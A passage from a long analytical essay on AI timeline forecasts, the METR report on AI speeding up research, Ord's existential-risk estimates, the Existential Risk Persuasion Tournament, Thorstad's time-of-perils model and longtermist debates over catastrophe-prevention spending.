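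Lifland accepted several of the errors and corrected the model. That correction, along with a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July. But the authors defended the shape of the curve. They argued that if AI will one day outperform people on tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at some date, so the doublings have to speed up. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog replied that an AI could be superhuman with a finite horizon. A software engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career engineering does ten years of it, the reader argued, so an AI with a reliable ten-year horizon would already be ahead of any one person.

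titotal had the better of this argument, at least about the model's reliability. By August 2026 the authors themselves listed it among their method's "huge weaknesses" that people disagree strongly about how much the doublings will speed up, and that this can produce vastly different dates. Lifland had also never trusted the model completely. It gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he put his own median at 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes.

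### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its old model with the *AI Futures Model*, which simulates AI progress as a feedback loop. Computing power and human researchers improve AI, and better AI speeds up progress by taking over some of the coding and later some of the choice of experiments. The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, largely because the authors now expected a smaller research speedup from AI that could not yet do all the coding.

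In early 2026, Kokotajlo's probability distribution for AGI was broad, with a median of 2030. His distribution for superintelligence was broader, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2195, while Lifland's interval ran from 2028 to 2165. Kokotajlo therefore gave a one in ten chance that superintelligence was more than 150 years away, despite his reputation for confidence about short timelines.

### A forecaster with later dates

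Ege Erdil, a researcher who worked at the forecasting group Epoch AI, moved his forecast earlier while Kokotajlo moved his later. In the 2023 exercise in which Cotra's median was about 2036, Kokotajlo's was 2027 and Erdil's was about 40 years away, or roughly 2063. By 2025, Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045 and Kokotajlo's AGI median was 2028, which narrowed the gap between them from about 36 years to 17.

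Erdil still argued for timelines of decades rather than years, because AI was far from carrying out long projects coherently and its past gains had come with enormous increases in computing power, which companies cannot keep up for long. Erdil also doubted that automated researchers could improve AI very fast by themselves, because they would need computing power to test their ideas.

Forecasts depend heavily on this last point. If research is limited mainly by experiments, AI that writes code ten times faster will speed up progress by much less than tenfold, and many years of ordinary progress could follow the full automation of coding. If research is limited mainly by researchers' work, Kokotajlo's feedback loop can accelerate progress rapidly. In 2025 there was little direct evidence either way.

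### Earlier dates again in 2026

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder (its milestone for full coding automation) from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to four, because new models had kept to the faster growth seen since 2024. He was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the time horizon needed for the milestone from three years to one. That brings the milestone forward by about another six months, at four months per doubling.

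The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), brought the dates forward only slightly but relied less on time horizons. Its preferred measure was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and expected the part above 1 to double every five months. The Automated Coder would arrive at an uplift of about 20. For the part above 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which counted from August 2026 gives May 2028.

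The answer depends heavily on the starting point. In April, Anthropic's employees had estimated their own uplift at 4, and their surveys implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Those figures put the milestone in early 2027. Kokotajlo thought the employees were probably overestimating. An earlier METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR considered those figures too low.

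Kokotajlo took some comfort in uplift, company revenue and time horizons all leading to about the same date. But he chose the parameters for all three, and the authors admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. From this update on, their forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Previously, some of the authors had assumed this but the group's documents had implied the opposite, so their older dates are not quite comparable.

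### The METR report of November 2026

The largest single revision came after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Its researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had historically (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Progress comes from both more computing power and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half and only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, the work must speed up ninefold (three squared).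 Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra put this at four to nine times, then raised it to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about twelve times.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution to the acceleration was a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. Their assumption that AI would not speed up research much before it could do all the coding, which had pushed their dates back the most in December 2025, turned out to be wrong.

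All the authors now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

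Their simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate for November, and a later date if those futures must also match the slower acceleration of May. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

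Other forecasters agreed more on the direction of the change than on its size. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thought many of them should have moved their dates months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months.

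The report also bears on Erdil's argument about experiments. If AI has already doubled the pace of progress, a shortage of computing power has not so far stopped faster research from producing better AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, regards this as strong evidence that AI research will soon be fully automated, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating to superintelligence. The second claim holds only if the feedback loop keeps strengthening even when computing power stays fixed.

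Outsiders can check only part of this. METR studied one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, including their reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

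### How the near-term predictions have held up

Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can already be scored. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, with more data, they had raised their estimate to 70–90%.

Individual predictions varied widely around that average. In the first grading, according to Second Thoughts, AI's speedup of software research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while the leading companies' revenue was 80% of the prediction. Revenue has since overtaken the prediction. The scenario was also close on the automation of coding in early 2026 and on how far Chinese models trail American ones. But China has not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the companies' security is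 worse than predicted. The largest numerical error was the prediction that AI would become a much more prominent public issue, at least as measured by the survey the authors had chosen.

After METR's report, AI 2027's authors calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of their scenario. This is compatible with the 70–90% figure, because it concerns only one quantity, which they had previously thought was far behind. But everything else in the scenario depends on that quantity, so for forecasting it should count for more than the misses on China or public opinion.

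Cotra's short-range forecasts were too slow. In January 2026 Cotra expected that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In March, Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the estimated task length for the best AI had already risen from about five hours to about twelve. The uncertainty ranged from 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. Cotra returned to the other predictions that summer in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), after AI had proved a series of theorems that cast doubt on a forecast that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal.

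### When a named year passes

Many people took "2027" as a prediction that AGI would arrive that year. If it doesn't, they may dismiss the forecasters and anyone associated with them. Press coverage has already done some damage to the forecasters' credibility. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* was one of several reports that Kokotajlo had pushed back the date when AI might destroy humanity. Lifland replied that journalists had compared the most likely year from the old forecast with the median from the new one, and had mistaken Lifland's settings on the group's website for Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median had moved by less than three years between the two forecasts.

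The authors mainly answer that they never said they were confident in 2027. They stressed their uncertainty in the scenario, and in November 2025 they added a note to its first page saying that their medians were later. Lifland also thinks it is legitimate to write a story about the most likely year, as long as that year is not at an extreme of the distribution and the authors are open about what they are doing. A sympathetic reader replied that the public would not notice such distinctions, and that a story set between 2028 and 2030 would have stayed relevant for longer.

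That reader has a point about communication. The authors published their medians but put another year in the title, and the title is what people remember. But the detail that exposed them to ridicule also made it possible to grade them, which nobody can do with a warning that AI may arrive "soon". Their later *AI 2040* is a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) explained, but readers could easily mistake it for the earlier forecast moved back by 13 years.

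*AI 2040* came out in July 2026, four months before METR's report, so the authors already wanted a slowdown when their medians were later. The new dates led them to call for a slowdown more urgently, starting with an industry-wide pause.

Their new forecast also puts their reputations at greater risk. In April 2025 even Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had a median of 2028, so he thought 2027 would probably pass without AGI. Now all of them think it more likely than not that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. If the year ends without one and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, their prediction will have been wrong.

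## The Precipice and the claim that this century is unusually dangerous

How much the next few decades matter to a longtermist depends on how dangerous they are and on whether humanity will be safer afterwards. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the following hundred years. The philosopher David Thorstad has since shown that a high risk makes preventing catastrophe astronomically valuable only if the risk soon falls and stays very low.

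### Ord's estimates and how they have changed

Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that AI with goals at odds with ours would cause an existential catastrophe within the century, and a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics would. He put nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers at 1 in 10,000 combined. Most of the remaining risk came from human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen (1 in 30) and a group of lesser ones (1 in 50). If these risks are independent, the total risk is about 18%, or roughly one in six. Without AI, it would be about 9%.

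The estimate of natural risk has the firmest basis. Our species has existed for about 3,000 centuries, and if that risk had been even 1 in 100 per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been less than one in a trillion. There is no comparable record for AI or engineered viruses, so the estimates for those risks rest on judgement. *The Precipice* warns against treating them as precise, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes the caveat that their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude".

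*The Precipice Revisited*, a talk Ord gave in February 2024, has no new numbers, because the old ones were mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten and none had moved that far, but it does give the direction in which each had moved. Climate risk was down, partly because people had cut emissions enough that they were no longer following the worst of the standard scenarios. Scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which showed that the extreme outcomes had been less likely all along.

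Ord thought nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in February 2026, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace had left the field. He had kept his estimate of the risk low partly because there was no known way for a war with existing arsenals to cause extinction, but he now expected those arsenals to grow.

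Ord saw no clear direction in the risks from pandemics and AI. Scientists had produced Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years, but governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and AI was making dangerous biology easier to learn. Ord was somewhat reassured that the leading AI systems were now language models, which are not inherently agents and have learned a lot about human values from human writing. Companies have since turned language models into agents, as Ord thought they would be able to, and this weakens that reassurance. He also worried about competition between the largest technology companies, but governments had begun to take the risk from AI seriously.

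### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ord's estimates are one person's, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected estimates from 169 superforecasters and experts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the LEAP panel, held the tournament from June to October 2022. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons, and discussed them in teams. The institute paid for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

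Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so for questions beyond 2030 the institute also asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest. The participants who did best at this gave lower estimates of extinction risk. As Hadshar explained in a summary of the AI results written with the institute, this is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right. The superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

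In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The institute defined catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
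|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | – | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Natural causes | 0.01% | – | 0.0043% |
| All causes | about 17% | 6% | 1% |

Ord and the superforecasters nearly agree about nuclear war, and the experts were more worried about it than Ord. But Ord's figure for AI is 26 times the superforecasters', and his figure for engineered pathogens is 330 times theirs. Ord also counts futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, which could account for some of the gap over AI. This difference explains less of the gap over pathogens, because the main way a pandemic could cause an existential catastrophe without killing nearly everyone is through a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

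The tournament also recorded when people expected the danger to come, which Ord's single figure for the century leaves out.

| Median chance of a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (superforecasters) | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI (superforecasters) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI (experts) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Natural causes (superforecasters) | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% |

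The superforecasters estimated a fairly steady nuclear risk, at about 0.06% a year until 2050 and 0.04% a year afterwards. Their estimate of AI risk is close to zero until 2030, then rises about thirtyfold to 0.036% a year. So in 2022 they thought nuclear weapons were by far the greater danger for the rest of the decade. Yet when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, they gave the largest share to AI, perhaps because they thought work on AI risk was underfunded.

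Few people changed their minds, despite the prizes for persuasion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants sought evidence to confirm what they already believed, since nobody could soon prove them wrong about 2100. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. Some participants blamed the format instead. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and said they had forgotten the details by the time it arrived.

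There are reasons to doubt both groups' numbers. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective-altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and half of the experts dropped out. The wording of the questions may also have strongly affected the estimates. When the institute asked members of the public for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. An institute staff member thought the wording affected the tournament's participants less, because the experts had already considered the questions and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

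### What later checks found

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports results for the 38 of 172 questions that could be scored by September 2025. Both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI won gold that July, and several systems had perfect scores a year later, according to Planned Obsolescence. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

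Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that current trends would continue. The more accurate forecasters did not appear to give higher or lower estimates of existential risk. The experts' better record on AI is a reason to trust them somewhat more on that subject, but it rests on four benchmarks that all measure the same wave of progress, so it is not much evidence about extinction.

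A follow-up survey suggests that the superforecasters' later AI dates explain only part of the gap between their estimates of extinction risk and the experts'. In this smaller sample, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225% and the experts' was 2%. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, the medians rose to 1% and 6%, so the experts' estimate went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. The rest of the gap remains because the two groups also disagree about what AI would do once it arrived. Many superforecasters doubted that AI would have a way to kill everyone, or a reason to.

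### Why the far future counts for little if the danger never ends

Ord's total of one in six may seem to make a strong case for preventing catastrophe. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, showed that a high risk can have the opposite effect. The basic model is Ord's own, from an appendix to *The Precipice*. Suppose that every century of human life is worth the same amount, v, and that in every century there is the same chance, r, of extinction. Humanity enjoys the first century's value only if it survives that century, the second only if it survives both, and so on:

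value of the future = v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + …

Call this sum V. Multiplying V by (1−r) gives the same series without its first term, so V(1−r) = V − v(1−r). Rearranging gives

V = v(1−r)/r.

If humanity faced a one-in-six risk of extinction every century, the expected value of its whole future would equal that of five centuries like this one. The number of lives that could exist in a billion years would hardly affect this value, because humanity would almost certainly die out long before then.

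Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it secures this century's value plus a future that is again worth V, or v + v(1−r)/r = v/r in total. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving this century's risk is worth 0.5v whether the risk starts at one in six or one in a thousand. At one in six, halving it raises the chance of survival by one in twelve. Survival is worth 6v, so the gain is 6v/12 = 0.5v. A higher risk leaves more to prevent, but it also makes the future beyond this century shorter, and the two effects cancel out.

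Halving existential risk would be worth half the value of a century, which is an enormous amount of good because billions of people will live in this one. But no one person can halve the risk. An effort that cuts it by one part in a trillion would be worth a trillionth of the century's value, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty could do more good.

More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, halving this century's one-in-six risk is worth 3v. If value grows with the square of time, halving that risk is worth 33v. If value stays constant, halving the risk in every century forever is worth only 6v, because a risk of one in twelve per century still ends humanity fairly soon.

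The result changes greatly if the risk falls after this century, as the "time of perils" hypothesis holds. Suppose the chance of extinction is one in six this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth v divided by 1/10,000, or 10,000v. Halving this century's risk still raises the chance of survival by one in twelve, but the gain is now 10,000v/12, or about 833v. That is more than 1,600 times the gain if the risk stayed at one in six.

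The danger must also end soon. If the perilous period lasts N centuries, halving the risk in the first of them still leaves the others to survive. Thorstad's general formula, where V_safe is the value of a future at the later, lower risk, is

gain = fv[1 − (1−r)^N] + r(1−r)^(N−1) × f × V_safe.

The table applies it to halving a risk of one in six this century.

| Length of the perilous period | Later risk 1 in 100 per century | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
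|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 8.3v | 83v | 833v |
| 5 centuries | 4.3v | 40v | 402v |
| 10 centuries | 2.0v | 17v | 162v |
| 20 centuries | 0.7v | 3.1v | 27v |
| 50 centuries | 0.5v | 0.5v | 0.6v |

*High risk, low reward*, Thorstad's later version of the paper, explains the effect with two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. If the danger ends after the weekend, as it does for one of them, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving until then. The other faces it all year and is very unlikely to survive whatever they do, so they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

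### Would the danger really end?

Longtermists who think existential risk is high usually blame new technology. Thorstad points out that technology will become more powerful, so the same reasoning seems to imply that the risk will rise. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a similar objection in his 2022 essay *Against Longtermism*. He thinks our period is unlikely to be uniquely dangerous, because each advance lets more people do catastrophic damage, by accident or on purpose. Ord expects our wisdom to catch up with our power, but Schwitzgebel sees little argument for this, and thinks that only a permanent change in human inclinations or abilities could keep the risk low for millions of years. Even cooperation might be dangerous if it left everyone dependent on a single system that could fail.

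A common reason for optimism is space settlement, since a disaster on one planet would spare the others. Thorstad accepts that settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes. But on Ord's figures natural risks are a tiny part of the total risk, and a hostile superintelligence or an engineered virus that reached everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars too. The distance between stars might protect our descendants, but only after many millennia, and by then the perilous period would already have lasted too long. A commenter on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* replied that if each colony founds another every century, there could be over a million after twenty centuries. Colonists in sealed habitats would also have warning of a plague on Earth. These replies are good ones for accidents and ordinary pandemics, but weaker for an intelligent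 enemy trying to reach every colony.

Ord hopes humanity will become more prudent, patient and united as it matures. Thorstad finds this too vague to support such a large drop in risk and tests parts of it. A single world government would have more reason to reduce risk than any national one, because it would have more people to protect. But India and China each have more than 15% of the world's people, so a world government would have less than seven times as many to protect as either of them, and only twenty times as many as a country with 5%. In our example, the risk has to fall by a factor of more than 1,600. Political reforms can make governments more patient, but voters may reject a government much more patient than they are.

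Thorstad thinks one of the best arguments comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, each extra purchase means less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Under some conditions, the risk first rises and then falls towards zero. But the model assumes that risk comes from consumption, whereas the risks from AI and engineered viruses come from technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since people who learn to deflect asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. And the result assumes that societies spend the best amount on safety, while each country would prefer others to pay.

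In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could itself end the time of perils, because the question is too large for the paper. Many longtermists rely on that argument more than any other. *Duration of the time of perils* quotes a reply from Carl Shulman, an existential risk researcher who expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries. Some of Shulman's reasons concern ordinary technology, such as cheap detection of dangerous germs and small supply chains that can recover from disruption. But Shulman also expects aligned AI to block misaligned AI, and AI police to enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

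On this view, the AI timeline largely determines how long the perilous period lasts. If AI arrives in the 2030s and either destroys humanity or makes it permanently safe, the first row of the table applies, where preventing catastrophe is worth most. If AI arrives later, humanity spends longer exposed to other risks. However, someone can accept the short timelines in the previous section and still doubt that AI would make civilisation safe. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per century means the protection must last about a million years on average.

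If AI would remove the other dangers, delaying it leaves people exposed to them for longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delay tends to lower total risk if AI is dangerous compared with everything else, and to raise it otherwise. On Ord's figures, the non-AI risk is 9% per century, or about 0.09% a year, so a ten-year delay would add roughly 0.9 percentage points of risk. The delay would reduce total risk if it lowered AI's 10% risk to about 9% or less. On the superforecasters' extinction figures, a ten-year delay would have to remove about a fifth of the risk from AI to do the same.

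### How sure does one need to be?

A longtermist doesn't have to prove that safety is coming. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that the hypothesis should affect our judgement as long as it deserves some weight. In the example above, a 10% chance that risk falls to 1 in 10,000 after this century would be worth about 83v, compared with the 0.5v that halving the risk is worth if risk never falls. The possibility of lasting safety would add less than 0.5v only if its chance were below about 1 in 1,700.

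Thorstad calls this "the nontrivial probability gambit" in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, and replies that longtermists should argue for the probability instead of assuming it. That is fair, but the required probability is so low that a sceptic needs positive reasons to be nearly certain that the danger will not end, and doubts about space colonies and wise institutions aren't enough.

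A constant risk, even of 1 in 10,000 per century, also implies that humanity has practically no chance of lasting a billion years. But the philosopher Nick Beckstead, whom *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes, thinks it overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability that humans will survive that long. Another critic compared Thorstad's model to forecasting a basketball season by giving a team a 30% chance in every game. If the team wins most of its games, it was probably better than expected rather than lucky. Likewise, if a civilisation has survived eighty centuries that its members thought dangerous, it was probably in less danger than they feared.

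This helps the case for a long future but not necessarily the case for acting now. Suppose humanity is either always safe or always in great danger. Halving this century's risk would then do at most modest good, because there would be either no risk to reduce or little future to save. Multiplying the average risk by the average length of the future would still give an enormous number, but only by combining the danger of one world with the long future of the other. Preventing catastrophe is astronomically valuable only if the world is dangerous now and safe later, so longtermists who make this argument have to assign some probability to that kind of world.

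The economist Philip Trammell went further than most of Thorstad's critics. In the discussion *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David* (2025), he wrote that every important argument Thorstad had made on the subject "was refuted pretty unambiguously before it was written". This is too harsh on Thorstad's derivation, which is correct and surprised many readers. It is fairer as a criticism of using the derivation against people who already believed in a time of perils.

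### Is this the most influential time?

Derek Parfit, the philosopher whose work inspired much of longtermism, called the present "the hinge of history". William MacAskill doubted this claim in a 2019 online essay, *Are We Living at the Most Influential Time in History?*, and later in an academic paper. He defined the most influential time as the one when a longtermist would most want an extra unit of resources available for direct work. A time could be influential because it is dangerous, or because people are about to set the values that will govern the future.

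The first argument is about what probability to assign before looking at the evidence. If humanity has a long future, this century is one of a great many, and the chance that a randomly chosen century is the most influential is tiny. It is about one in a million on the standard argument's low estimate of future lives. The larger the future longtermists hope to protect, the smaller this chance becomes.

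MacAskill did not think the evidence was strong enough to overcome such odds, since arguments that our time is special are speculative and easy to get wrong. He also argued that people's ability to shape the long-run future has grown as they have learned more, so later generations will probably be better placed to do so than we are. Someone in 1700 who wanted to prevent extinction could not have known about AI or engineered viruses, and we may be equally ignorant of what matters most.

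Ord objected to giving every century the same starting chance of being decisive. He preferred a rule like Laplace's, which estimates the chance of a first occurrence from how long one has already waited. After 3,000 centuries of human history without a decisive moment, the chance of one in the next century would be about 1 in 3,000, however long the future is. Counting people instead of centuries raises the chance to roughly one in ten, because about a tenth of everyone born by the end of this century will have been born during it. Early generations also have the unique power to prevent everyone after them from existing.

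The choice of starting point therefore changes the odds by a factor of up to 100,000, and there is no agreed rule for choosing one. But there is evidence that the present is unusual. If the world economy grew 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would become 10^86 times larger, and 10^86 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Such growth can only be brief, and so can the period in which all of humanity lives on one planet. MacAskill accepted that considerations like these had some merit, but not that they made this the most influential time. Longtermists need only a much weaker claim, because getting through a dangerous century is worthwhile even if a later one turns out to matter more.

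By 2025 MacAskill was far more concerned with the near future. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They expected people to face new weapons, AI-backed dictatorships, a race for resources in space and the question of what rights digital minds should have, in quick succession. MacAskill could hold this view and still think that a later time might matter more, but it weakens his argument for expecting later generations to be better placed to act. If the important choices come within one decade, other people may make them while an altruist waits for better knowledge.

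## The 2022 dispute over whether the far future changes what to do now

In April 2022 Scott Alexander argued that longtermists rarely disagree in practice with thoughtful short-termists, meaning people who plan for the next hundred years or so. Both groups expect the main dangers within decades, so both have reason to prevent them whatever they think about the far future. William MacAskill doubted that the two groups agreed even then, and thought any agreement could easily end. Later calculations mostly support Alexander on government spending, but they support MacAskill more on some charitable giving and, above all, on how fast to build superintelligence.

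### A one-in-a-million chance

Alexander began by looking for a case where longtermists and short-termists would disagree. In his example, you can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or have a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and a short-termist has no preference. A longtermist would much rather try to prevent the war, because the war would also keep every later generation from existing. Alexander admitted that he had rigged the example, since nobody can end a billion people's poverty with certainty.

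He thought the disagreement disappears at realistic prices. A one-in-a-million chance of averting the end of humanity saves, on average, about 7,000 of the people now alive. The charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest proven ways to save lives, would need about $30 million to save that many. A short-termist should therefore pay up to $30 million for that chance, and a longtermist should pay far more. But *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* doubts that any longtermist is asking for the extra money, because nobody can reliably calculate probabilities that small, and $30 million ought to reduce the risk by much more than one in a million.

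Alexander allowed exceptions for very slow economic projects and gradual changes in society's values. An extra 0.01% of growth a year would make the world only half a percent richer after fifty years, but about 10% richer after a thousand. He rarely saw longtermists working on such things. Most expected AI to end or transform civilisation within a century, so they saw little point in a gain that takes a thousand years to build up. The agreement Alexander described therefore results partly from AI timelines. Longtermists who expected nothing dramatic before the year 2500 would have much more reason to work on growth and values, and few short-termists would join them.

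In a later exchange, Alexander said his longtermism came down to a feeling that human extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. Anyone who shares that feeling already gives future generations some weight, so his thoughtful short-termist may not be entirely short-termist.

### Why MacAskill thought the agreement was fragile

MacAskill agreed that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. He objected to recruiting people to support a means instead of the goal one cares about. If you persuade people to eat less meat for their health, for example, they may replace beef with chicken, which doesn't help the animals.

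MacAskill gave three examples of how this could go wrong with existential risk. If AI progress slowed and the danger seemed to recede, people who had joined only to save their own lives would leave instead of turning to the next-best way of helping future generations. They might also ignore the chance that AI remains under control but someone uses it to lock in poor values permanently, which he thought could eliminate a large share of the future's expected value. And some might decide that AI could give them a blissful digital immortality, that the risk was small by comparison, and that AI development should speed up.

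AI progress has sped up since then, so nobody has tested the first prediction. The second describes much of what longtermists now call better-futures work, which attendees at the 2026 Summit wanted to expand. In 2026, one of longtermism's founders published an argument similar to the third.

Alexander and MacAskill also disagreed about what to tell the public. Alexander wanted to open with the danger to "you and everyone you know". MacAskill cited message tests in which longtermism and existential risk did about equally well with educated people, while AI came last of about ten risks that the government might prepare for. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public action. People's concern about AI rises more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental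 health. Alexander's pitch is not necessarily more persuasive just because it asks listeners to accept less philosophy.

### What it costs to save someone alive today

The disagreement about money is easier to test, because governments will pay far more to save a life than charities need to. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $11.8 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth the cost, while GiveWell's charities save one for roughly $3,000 to $5,500. A project that saves lives for $100,000 each is therefore a bargain for a government, but a donor could save many more lives by giving the same money to GiveWell's charities.

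In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley made the case for government spending on catastrophe prevention without counting future generations. They combined Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5% estimate for a full-scale nuclear war. This gives a 17% chance over the next century of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one of these disasters in the next ten years, which is about ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

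They then costed a ten-year programme for the United States, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new germs, arms-control measures and AI safety research. It would cost less than $400 billion. They assumed that it would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
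- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million each, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

The programme passes the cost-benefit test even with the cautious numbers that Shulman and Thornley chose throughout. Their best guess is that it would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

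They also calculated that 80% of the years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans alive in 2025. The share would be much smaller for a catastrophe in 2075, because many of today's adults would have died of other causes by then. So someone who expects a catastrophe sooner has less need of longtermism to justify preventing it.

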